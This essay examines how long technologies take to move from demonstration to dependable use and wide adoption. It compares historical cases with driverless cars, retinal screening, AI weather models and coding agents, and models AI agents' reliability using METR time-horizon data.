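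*From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* (Hanney, Wooding and colleagues, 2020), written while the vaccine effort was under way, lists four ways to shorten such work: spend more, do steps in parallel, start a step before the previous one has succeeded, and improve procedures. The American company Inovio, for example, continued animal studies during its first human trial, and funders planned factories before anyone knew which vaccine would work. The atomic bomb project had also used the first three methods. It built plants for several ways of making bomb material at once, and nobody had test-fired the design of the uranium bomb that destroyed Hiroshima.

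The short development times given for COVID-19 vaccines and the atomic bomb leave out a lot of earlier work. Inovio and the University of Oxford's Jenner Institute had already been developing vaccines against MERS, a related coronavirus. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, founded in 2017, had been funding research on an unknown future "Disease X". Mills's *Energy advancements have a habit of changing society* starts its account of nuclear energy with the splitting of the atom in 1917, which would make the bomb a 28-year project.

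The long count is suited to asking how long a new scientific idea takes to matter, and the short count to asking how quickly a rich and determined organisation can apply mature knowledge to a new purpose. The second question is often the better one to ask about AI, because a developer can apply an existing model to a new task.

Gross and colleagues date nuclear power from 1941, and in France it took until 1980 to reach 20% of its peak capacity. Much the same physics had an enormous effect through the bomb in under seven years, but took 39 years to reach ordinary commercial use. The bomb was also faster because it needed only one customer and so did not have to diffuse.

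### Technologies that never arrived

Failed technologies tend to be missing from the data, which makes adoption look faster and more likely than it is. Suppose ten technologies are demonstrated successfully. Six come into use after 3, 5, 7, 9, 12 and 15 years, and four are still unused after 20. A historian who studies only the six will report a median of 8 years and a 67% chance of coming into use within ten years. For all ten, the median is 13.5 years, halfway between the fifth and sixth values, and the chance is 40%. The four unknown values don't affect the median because they are all above 15.

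Gross and colleagues deliberately left out failures, and Fink and colleagues studied only technologies that spread widely in both rich and poor countries. Gross and colleagues did include LED lights, which had not reached the 20% mark by 2016, and counted them as having taken 24 years when calculating the median. If LED lights turn out to need more than 39 years, the median for all 13 technologies rises from 32 years to 39.

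In medicine the distortion is far larger. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues cite an earlier count of 101 very promising discoveries published in leading basic-science journals between 1979 and 1983. By 2003 only five had led to a licensed treatment, and only one of those was in extensive use. Someone who had applied the 24-year median to all 101 would have expected about half to succeed by 2007. The chance of failure matters much more here than the length of the delay. In *Materializing research promises*, Ioannidis calls the record "inefficient and disappointing".

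Leaving out slow technologies can also make progress look faster than it is. A slow invention from 1900 has had time to spread and enter the data, but an equally slow one from 2000 has not. This may explain some of the apparent shortening of waits over time, but probably not all of it, since the decline in waits is large and goes back two centuries.

### Choosing what to compare with

A forecaster can also go wrong in choosing the comparison class, the set of past cases they treat as similar to the new one. Energy researchers have argued about this choice for years. Elektor's *How Long Will It Take?* summarises a 2016 paper in which Benjamin Sovacool described ten energy transitions that took between one and 16 years. *Historical energy transitions* gives thirty years for the fastest change within a single sector. Sovacool counts French nuclear power as quick because he times only the switch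 within France, which took roughly a decade, while Gross and colleagues count it as slow because they start with the wartime research.

Grubler, Wilson and Nemet (2016) replied to Sovacool in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions*. In Gross and colleagues' summary of the reply, the quick cases were mostly replacements for something older, technologies already proven in another market, or products with obvious benefits to the buyer. Slow transitions needed several technologies, networks and institutions to change together.

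An AI model that helps with office work could be compared with several classes of technology. As a replacement product, it would take about 27 years to go from prototype to widespread use. As a general-purpose technology like electricity, it might take 40 years to affect productivity. If it resembles a new generation of mobile network, it would reach most countries within two to eight years of launch. These figures also have different endpoints: widespread use, an effect on productivity, and availability in most countries. A past case is useful to the extent that moving between the two stages of interest required waiting for the same things, such as construction, a regulator's approval, or old equipment wearing out. If several classes still seem reasonable, the forecast should be a range that covers them.

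### Software delivered through the internet

Online software has reached outside users even faster than the historical trend predicts. Fink and colleagues found that the typical wait between a technology's invention and its first use in a country falls by about 1.1% for each year later the technology was invented. Their fitted line predicts a wait of roughly eight years for a technology invented in 2022. A separate line for inventions since 1990 predicts about a year and a half, but it is based on three generations of mobile networks. ChatGPT took days because the networks and devices it needed were already in place. According to WIPO, the United States accounted for more than 70% of the world's traffic to generative AI services at launch and only about 25% a month later.

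The "days" are counted from the public release, however. OpenAI had built GPT-3, an earlier model of the same general kind, by 2020, so measuring the lag as for solar power would give at least two years. For a model that runs on its developer's computers, the lag from demonstration to outside access depends mainly on when the developer chooses to release it, and historical averages are little help in predicting that.

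There is weaker evidence that deep, regular use now spreads faster too. Fink and colleagues report that developing countries use 4G 35% more intensively than rich ones, after lagging behind on most older technologies. But their mobile network data count everyone who lives within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it. WIPO left generative AI out of this analysis because its history is too short.

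The economic effect of computers was slow to appear. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, notes that American labour productivity began to speed up only around 1997, after some forty years of computing. Other economists blamed the delay on poor statistics or said computers had been oversold. David gave the same explanation he had given for electricity, that firms needed new skills, forms of organisation and rules, which usually take "decades, rather than years" to put in place.

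AI should take less time than that, because it runs on machines that firms already own and improves without firms having to rebuild anything. They still have to reorganise work around it, and some uses, such as driverless cars, also need physical equipment and permits. A visible effect on productivity will therefore probably come years after firms gain access, though a delay of forty years would be surprising.

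These delays don't protect against a small group that wants to misuse a model, because such a group, like the US government in 1945, can cause an effect without waiting for anyone else to adopt the technology. For a threat modeller, the relevant lag is the time from outside access to the first competent misuse, which none of these historical datasets measures.

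## Four AI cases: driverless cars, medical imaging, weather forecasting and programming

Members of the public first rode in a driverless car 33 years after the first motorway demonstration. A coding agent, which writes and tests software with little supervision, went on general sale nine months after its developer first showed it. The table dates the six stages for four AI cases, which can be compared with the telegraph and the tiltrotor. Medical imaging has no single starting date, so its column follows one product, automatic screening of the retina.

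| Stage | Driverless cars | Retinal screening | Weather models | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory success | 1986 | By 2016 | By early 2022 | By early 2024 |
| Public demonstration | 1987 | November 2016 | February 2022 | March 2024 |
| Outside access | October 2020 | April 2018 | 2023 | December 2024 |
| Dependable performance | About 2019, in one suburban area | 2018, in a trial | By 2025 | During 2025, for many tasks |
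| Adoption | 15 US cities by October 2026 | Still slow | From February 2025 | Routine by 2026 |
| Effect | Fewer injuries per mile driven | Not yet visible nationally | Better hurricane forecasts | Unsettled |

### Driverless cars

In 1986 a five-ton Mercedes van drove itself around a Daimler-Benz skid pan at up to 36 km/h. The next summer it covered more than 20 km of empty Autobahn and reached 96 km/h, its top speed. The project then moved quickly to real traffic, according to Dyna-Vision, a website about the work of the van's designer, Ernst Dickmanns. In 1994 two saloon cars drove more than 1,000 km on busy three-lane motorways around Paris, with guests on board. They followed other vehicles and decided when to change lanes, though a safety driver had to approve each change.

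Two longer trips followed in 1995. NavLab 5, a minivan from Carnegie Mellon University, steered itself for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles from Pittsburgh to San Diego, according to the university's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015). It controlled only the steering. Dickmanns's car, which also controlled its own speed, then did about 95% of the driving on a trip from Munich to Odense in Denmark. Dyna-Vision's *A.3.8 Long distance drive VaMP 1995* puts the longest stretch without human intervention at about 160 km. The car had no view behind it on this trip, so the safety driver triggered each of its roughly 400 lane changes.

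Most of the work was in the few per cent of driving that the 95% and 98% figures leave out. Fresh tarmac without lane markings, low sun and shadows all forced the American researchers to take the wheel. Dickmanns's black-and-white cameras could not tell the yellow lines at roadworks from the usual white ones. A driverless taxi has to handle all of this itself, and the rarer a failure is, the more miles it takes to find. Dean Pomerleau, one of the two Carnegie Mellon researchers on the trip, recalled that the team was predicting full autonomy in 10 to 20 years. A public driverless service took 25, so the forecast was fairly good.

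DARPA, the US military's research agency, used prizes to try to speed up the development of driverless cars. In March 2004, none of the 15 finalists completed its desert route. Nineteen months later, five teams finished a 132-mile desert course, according to DARPA's *Grand Challenge*. The 2007 contest added intersections, parking and vehicles with human drivers, and six teams finished, by DARPA's count. Extrapolating from these three results would have led people to expect robot taxis well before 2020.

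Google began its self-driving project, now called Waymo, in 2009. In 2012 Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode in one of its cars with a trained test driver and a police escort. Waymo's *On the road with self-driving car user number one* (2016) describes a ride he took alone in Austin in 2015, which the company calls the first fully driverless ride on public roads. The car's top speed was 25 mph.

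It took another five years to turn that ride into a service:

- On 19 October 2017 Waymo began testing minivans in Chandler, Arizona, with an employee in the back seat and nobody at the wheel, as Krisher (2017), in *Waymo rolls out autonomous vans without human drivers*, reported.
- In summer 2019 it began carrying a few hundred selected customers without safety drivers. The Star's *Waymo begins fully driverless rides for all Arizona customers* (2020) notes that they had to sign non-disclosure agreements.
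- On 8 October 2020 it opened the driverless service to the public around Phoenix. Earlier that year, according to Waymo (2020), only 5–10% of its rides had been fully driverless.

Dependable performance took longest, and it had to come before outside access, because a passenger cannot check a car's decisions in time.

Waymo reached San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. By October 2026 it operated in 15 US cities, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). In February it had reported more than 400,000 rides a week. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculated from the regulator's data that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California alone in September, a record for the state.

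The service still has limits that the ride count doesn't show. It stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026. Hubbard reports that its cars carried no passenger for nearly 48% of their California miles that summer, and that remote staff had to help a stopped car about once every 200 miles. The cars are "driverless" in that nobody inside is driving, but people elsewhere still step in. Waymo also loses a great deal of money, though outsiders can't tell exactly how much because Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports its results together with those of several smaller ventures. The group lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter. Permits have also delayed expansion. Waymo had planned to start commercial service in London in September 2026, but *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas* (Popa, 2026) reported in the middle of that month that it still had no permit.

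By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo estimates that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about three crashes instead of 58. It estimates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury.

Those are the company's own figures, but an outside study broadly supports them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind normally reported to the police. The second figure varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the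 sample was small. It is also less reliable than the injury figure, because researchers had to judge which minor bumps a human driver would have reported.

In the same places and years, people drove about 222 billion miles, or more than 4,000 for every mile Waymo's cars drove. The effect is real for people who ride in or walk near the cars, but Waymo drove far too few miles during the study period to change a city's accident statistics.

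### Medical imaging

AI for medical imaging became famous in November 2016, when Gulshan, Peng and colleagues published *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Retinal Fundus Photographs*. They trained a Google neural network on 128,175 photographs of the back of the eye to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. On the larger of two test sets, at its more sensitive setting, the network flagged 97.5% of the cases that needed a specialist and cleared 93.4% of the others. Eye doctors were about as accurate.

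That same autumn Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten.

In April 2018, 17 months after Google's paper, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a retinal screening system from the Iowa company IDx. It was the first AI product that the agency allowed to make a screening decision without a doctor interpreting the image. IDx had started work long before 2016, so the 17 months do not measure how long one system took. The company had to run a trial with 900 patients at ten primary care sites, where IDx-DR correctly identified about 87% of those with more than mild disease and about 90% of those without it.

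Google's system went into clinics in Thailand from late 2018. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 of them for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. Patients had previously waited up to ten weeks for a specialist to read their photographs, so an answer within minutes should have been a large improvement. But in the first six months, the system rejected 21% of the 1,838 images it received. It was set to reject poor images for safety, and nurses often took the photographs in rooms they could not darken properly. Patients whose images failed had to visit a specialist elsewhere, which some could not easily do. Slow internet connections also held up the queue.

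None of these problems was a wrong diagnosis, and a test on stored photographs could not have revealed them, because someone had already taken the photographs and thrown out the bad ones. The problems were also fixable. A later trial in Thailand, which Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2022, screened more than 7,000 patients with about 95% accuracy.

Adoption has taken longest and is far from complete. American doctors got a standard billing code for automatic retinal screening only in 2021. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu et al., 2023) found about 15,000 claims for this screening in a large database covering 2018 to mid-2023. More than 30 million Americans have diabetes, and doctors advise most of them to have regular eye exams.

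Radiology has followed a similar pattern on a larger scale. *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa, 2025) counts more than 700 FDA-cleared radiology models. Yet American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology posts in 2025, and radiologists' average income was $520,000, 48% higher than in 2015. Mousa points out that most of the models detect only one or a few conditions, that their accuracy often falls at hospitals whose scans they were not trained on, and that radiologists spend only about a third of their time interpreting images. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had been wrong about the timing, but not the direction.

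His ten years ended in the autumn of 2026. His prediction seems more accurate for particular tasks than for the whole profession. In the Swedish MASAI trial of more than 100,000 women, AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram. Radiologists still read every mammogram, but the number of readings fell by 44%. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, showed no increase in cancers that appeared between screenings.

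### Weather forecasting

A conventional forecast starts from measurements of the atmosphere and uses the laws of physics to calculate what will happen next. A supercomputer takes about an hour to produce a ten-day global forecast this way. AI models instead learn from decades of past weather how the atmosphere tends to change. In February 2022, researchers at Nvidia and several universities presented FourCastNet, which roughly matched the best physics-based model at short range. Huawei's Pangu-Weather appeared that November and was more accurate than the physics-based model on most of the measures its developers tested.

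Google DeepMind's GraphCast followed a month later. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) compared it with the leading physics-based system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). GraphCast was more accurate on 90% of 1,380 combinations of weather variable, altitude and lead time. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip.

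Outsiders could download these models by 2023, and ECMWF put forecasts from several of them on its website. That September, a live version of GraphCast predicted about nine days ahead that Hurricane Lee would reach Nova Scotia. According to DeepMind, traditional forecasts consistently predicted this only about six days ahead. One storm is weak evidence, but forecasters could check the model's forecasts against every later storm without putting anyone at risk.

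ECMWF put its own AI model into regular operation in February 2025, alongside its physics-based one. In June, the US National Hurricane Center began using a newer DeepMind model designed for tropical storms. In a preliminary check after the 2025 season, Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, found that the DeepMind model's five-day storm position forecasts were off by an average of 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the US government's main global model.

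The model did well again in 2026. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, found that through 6 September it had predicted storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days, and had about matched them on storm strength, which is notoriously hard to forecast. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. The official forecasters see the model's output before they write their own forecasts, so its lead on storm paths suggests that they do not yet give it as much weight as its record justifies.

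The longest step, from access to regular operation, took about two years. The full process from FourCastNet to ECMWF's operational model took three years, but it relied on much older work. The training data came from ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which combines decades of observations with a physics-based model. Each new forecast still requires an estimate of the atmosphere's initial state, based on data from satellites, balloons and weather stations.

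### Programming

AI programming tools reached outside users slightly before evidence that they worked was published. On 29 June 2021 the software company GitHub opened a preview of Copilot, which suggests the next lines of code as a programmer types. About a week later, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) described Codex, the OpenAI model behind Copilot. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems on the first try. Given 100 attempts at each problem, it solved 70.2% of the problems at least once.

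A tool that was wrong most of the time was still useful, because the programmer was already looking at the screen and would lose only a second or two ignoring a bad suggestion. GitHub put Copilot on general sale in June 2022 for $10 a month, after more than a million people had tried the preview.

A programming agent receives a description of a problem, finds the relevant files, changes them, runs the program and tries again if it fails. In March 2024 the start-up Cognition presented an agent called Devin, which resolved 13.86% of a sample of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects. The best earlier result by a system that had to find the right files itself was about 2%. Cognition opened Devin to the public that December, at $500 a month.

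At that point Devin was available but not dependable. Researchers at Answer.AI, a small research company, gave it 20 tasks over about a month. They reported in January 2025 that it had failed at 14, succeeded at three and produced unclear results on the other three. They also found it hard to predict which tasks would work.

Coding agents improved rapidly after that. Anthropic and OpenAI both released coding agents in the first half of 2025. In November, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 resolved about 81% of a cleaned-up set of similar bug reports. The rise from 14% overstates the progress somewhat, because the sets differ and newer models may have been trained on some of the solutions. By late 2026, agents often finished jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and AI wrote most of the code at the leading AI developers.

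Reaching dependable performance took longer than any other completed stage, but still less than two years from Devin's presentation. Studies disagree about how AI affects programmers' productivity.

### What sped them up and what slowed them down

The two fast cases differ from the two slow ones in several ways at once.

| Case | Cost of an error | Checking the output | New hardware or licence | Existing place for the product |
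|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | Injury or death | Millions of miles of driving | Both | Ride-hailing apps, but no rules for a car without a driver |
| Medical imaging | Missed disease or needless treatment | Slow, and needs a specialist | Licence, and often a camera | Yes for aids to radiologists, no for screening without a doctor |
| Weather forecasting | High, but forecasters have other models to compare | Automatic, within days | Neither | Yes, beside the existing models |
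| Programming | Usually low before the software is released | Often minutes, by running tests | Neither | Yes, in the programmer's editor |

The harm an error can do appears to matter most when nobody can catch the error in time. A bad hurricane forecast can kill people, yet weather models spread quickly because experienced forecasters checked their output before it reached the public. NavLab 5 also supports this. Its two researchers founded a company that sold a version of its steering software as a device to warn truck drivers when they drifted out of their lane. Much the same technology became a product long before driverless taxis did, because the driver stayed responsible and a false alarm was only annoying.

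When output is easy to check, users can throw away bad results and developers get a constant supply of graded examples to improve on. Weather forecasting and programming have both advantages. A radiology department, however, may wait months to learn whether a shadow on a scan was cancer, and sometimes it never finds out.

Waiting for a licence delays outside access but doesn't explain slow adoption afterwards. Hundreds of radiology products are licensed, yet many hospitals make little use of them. The Thai clinics did not lack a licence either, but they had trouble with lighting, internet connections and travel to a specialist. This suggests that fitting a product into people's existing work can be as hard as getting permission to sell it.

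Much of the pattern may instead reflect when each project started. Dickmanns began with 1980s processors, while the developers of weather models and coding agents started after 2020 with powerful chips, huge datasets and methods that other researchers had already developed. For most of the 33 years, nobody knew how to make driverless cars good enough, which probably would have delayed them whatever the law or the market allowed. A robot taxi project starting from scratch today would surely take less time.

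Four chosen cases can suggest causes but cannot prove them. Weather forecasting and programming both combine low risk, quick checking, no licence requirement and an existing place in the user's work, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these factors. It also leaves out failures, because all four technologies reached users. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, a rival to Waymo that carried paying passengers in San Francisco. In October 2023 one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. A history of driverless cars that followed Cruise instead of Waymo would have no date for dependable performance.

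## Reliability: from succeeding once to succeeding dependably

In 1995, experimental cars did 95% or more of the steering on long motorway trips, but a public driverless taxi service was still 25 years away. Part of the reason is that small chances of failure add up over a long job, so a success rate high enough for an impressive demonstration can be too low for someone who has to rely on the system.

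Suppose a task has *n* steps, an agent gets each one right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. If the steps are independent:

chance of finishing = p^n

An agent that gets 99% of steps right will finish a ten-step task 90% of the time and a hundred-step task only 37% of the time. To finish the hundred-step task 99% of the time, it has to get 99.99% of steps right. Improving from 99% to 99.9% per step raises the success rate on the hundred-step task from 37% to 90%, but raises the score on a test of single steps by less than one percentage point.

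### Time horizons

It's hard to count the steps in a real task because people divide the same task differently. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, instead measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed experts on a set of mostly software tasks and ran AI agents on the same ones. For each agent, they fitted a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the curve crosses 80%.

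A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a human newcomer, such as a freelancer who has never seen the project, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR mainly reports the 50% horizon because it is the easiest to estimate. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. If the grading is wrong on 2% of tasks, even a perfect agent scores 98%.

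Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The pace has since picked up, and in January 2026 METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 4.3 months (131 days). In November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months and says that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

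### A constant rate of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, pointed out that a simple rule fits the original METR data about as well as METR's own curve. Under this rule, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour has a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task, 25% for a two-hour task and 12.5% for a three-hour task. This is the earlier formula for *n* steps, with each minute counted as a step.

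The rule makes it possible to calculate any horizon from the 50% one. If λ is the failure rate, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is:

S(t) = e^(−λt)

To find the horizon T for a success rate *q*, set S(T) equal to *q* and solve, which gives T = −ln(q) ÷ λ. Dividing by the same expression for 50% removes λ:

T(q) ÷ T(50%) = ln(q) ÷ ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon (0.223 ÷ 0.693). The 99% horizon is 0.0145 times the 50% horizon (0.01005 ÷ 0.693), or about one seventieth of it.

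The same ratio gives a delay. Suppose the 50% horizon reaches eight hours today. The 80% horizon is then at 2.6 hours and has to grow by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.32 to reach eight. If all horizons double every *d* months:

delay = d × log₂(T(50%) ÷ T(q))

With a doubling time of four months, that comes to 6.5 months for 80% and about 24 months for 99%.

| Success rate needed | Share of the 50% horizon | If the 50% horizon is 40 hours | Delay after 50%, at a four-month doubling |
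|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 13 hours | 6.5 months |
| 90% | 0.15 | 6 hours | 11 months |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 35 minutes | 24 months |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 3.5 minutes | 38 months |

The delays shrink in proportion to the doubling time. Ord assumed a doubling every seven months and expected waits of about one year for 80% reliability and four years for 99%. At the 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reports, the waits are about six months and 22 months, and each extra nine beyond 99% takes about another 13 months.

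These figures hold only if the horizons at every reliability level double at the same pace. Kwa and colleagues measured nearly identical doubling times for the 50% and 80% horizons, at 212 and 213 days. Nobody has checked whether the 99% horizon doubles at that pace too.

### How well the constant rate fits

METR's measured pairs of horizons scatter around the predicted ratio of 0.32. Its original figures for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave 0.25. METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting in March 2026, and *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) quotes figures from that month that give a ratio of 0.36. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts, takes pairs for two OpenAI models from METR's reports. Their ratios are further from 0.32, though they predate the correction.

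| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Implied delay from 50% to 80%, at a four-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 figures | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 | 7.9 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, March 2026 figures | 55 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.36 | 5.8 months |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 | 8.8 months |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 | 9.8 months |

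The rule is therefore accurate enough to estimate that an 80% success rate comes about six to ten months after a 50% one. Its estimates for 99% are much less trustworthy, because small errors in the shape of the curve have a larger effect as the required success rate rises.

Ord has since changed his mind about the shape. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes his conclusion from 2026 that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". A common way to allow for this is the Weibull curve, which adds one number, κ:

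S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^κ)

Here *s* sets the time scale. When κ is 1 the failure rate is constant, and when κ is below 1 it falls over the course of the task. Zhao cites Hamilton's estimates that κ is 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. On this curve, every delay in the earlier table has to be divided by κ. The waits for 80% and 99% reliability are 7 and 27 months when κ is 0.9, and 11 and 41 months when it is 0.6. A falling failure rate makes success more likely on very long tasks, but more of the failures then happen on short ones, which makes the 99% horizon even shorter.

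Zhao disputes that the curve shows anything about how the failure rate changes within a task. Suppose half the tasks of each length are easy and half are hard, and the agent's failure rate stays constant during a task but is higher on hard ones. As tasks get longer, success on the hard ones becomes rare sooner. The remaining successes are mostly on easy tasks, so the average failure rate appears to fall. Ord had raised the same possibility in a 2025 footnote.

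Repeated runs of the same tasks show that an agent's average success rate partly reflects a mix of tasks it reliably completes and tasks it reliably fails. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and, according to Zhao, found that the runs either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Merlet Echavarría's 2026 analysis, also cited by Zhao, found that the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, the length at which it has a 50% chance of succeeding once. It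 would have been four times shorter if the runs were independent and the failure rate constant.

So a 50% success rate mostly reflects which tasks an agent can do, and only partly luck. If a company wants an agent to do one recurring job, that job may be in the "always succeeds" third, in which case the agent can do it dependably from the day the model comes out. A company that will hand the agent whatever turns up has to wait for the higher horizons.

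Confirming that a job is in the dependable third takes more runs than people tend to expect. At the 95% confidence level, six successes in six runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%. To support a claim of 99% reliability, a tester needs about 300 runs without a failure.

The formula also leaves out recovery from mistakes. People can fix their earlier mistakes, and Kwa and colleagues attribute part of the growth in horizons to models getting better at adapting to theirs. However, *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes experiments in which early errors made later ones more likely in models that did not reason before answering, while a reasoning version of Qwen3, a Chinese open-weight model, stayed fairly steady over 100 turns.

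The horizons themselves are also very noisy. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives METR's 50% estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Such an error matters less for the delays than for the horizons, because stretching all horizons equally doesn't change the ratio between them. It would change the date at which an agent reaches a given horizon, by about five months if horizons double every four.

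### Whether consistency improves as fast as accuracy

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton, 2026) tested reliability more directly. The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, and ran each model five times on each task. The tasks came from two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and combining them. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, and the study used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

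The study's main finding is that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The overall score averages measures of whether an agent behaves the same way each time, whether it copes with small changes to its instructions and surroundings, and whether its stated confidence matches its results.

Consistency was the weakest part. For each task they calculated:

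consistency = (2 × share of runs that succeed − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1 for consistency, and so does one that fails in all five. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Scores remained low even for the newest models, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can approach a problem in more ways and so vary more from run to run.

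This can be true even though METR found that the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon. Suppose that, out of ten tasks, an old agent always solves two, solves four half the time and never solves the other four. A new agent always solves five, solves four half the time and never solves one. Accuracy has risen from 40% to 70%, and the number of tasks a user can depend on the agent to solve has risen from two to five. The average consistency score is 0.6 for both agents, because reliable failures count as much as reliable successes. Dependable performance can therefore improve while the score stays flat, if the agent is unpredictable on as many tasks as before but those tasks are harder.

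The overall score also had limited room to rise because some parts of it were already close to their maximum. Most models handled technical faults and changes in data formats nearly as well as normal conditions. They had more trouble when instructions were reworded without changing their meaning, and the newest models were only modestly better at handling this.

Recent models are better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence is closer to how often they are right. But on GAIA, they have not become noticeably better at separating their successes from their failures, and some of the latest are worse. This matters for deployment because an agent that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, yet its user can't tell from those reports which answers to check.

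Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks and ran each with only one harness, so their evidence is narrow. They also point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant when a person reviews its work, as programmers do with Copilot, but unacceptable without that review.

### When one success is enough

Users who can discard failed runs need very little reliability, because they only need one run to succeed. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time and its runs are independent, the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds is 99.97%, while the chance that all five succeed is 33%.

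If each try independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that 60 tries all fail is 0.95^60, or 4.6%, so the chance of at least one success is about 95%. A user who stops at the first success needs 20 tries on average. The tries can also run in parallel, so 60 of them need not take longer than one.

Retrying can make the reliability lag negative. Under a constant failure rate, an agent has a 5% chance of succeeding on tasks 4.3 times as long as its 50% horizon. If horizons double every four months, a user who can accept a 5% success rate gets useful results on tasks of a given length about eight months before the 50% horizon reaches that length. That is 15 months before a user who needs 80%, and nearly three years before one who needs 99%, even if all three have access to the same models.

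METR's task set included 19 software tasks that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours. According to Cotra, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably.

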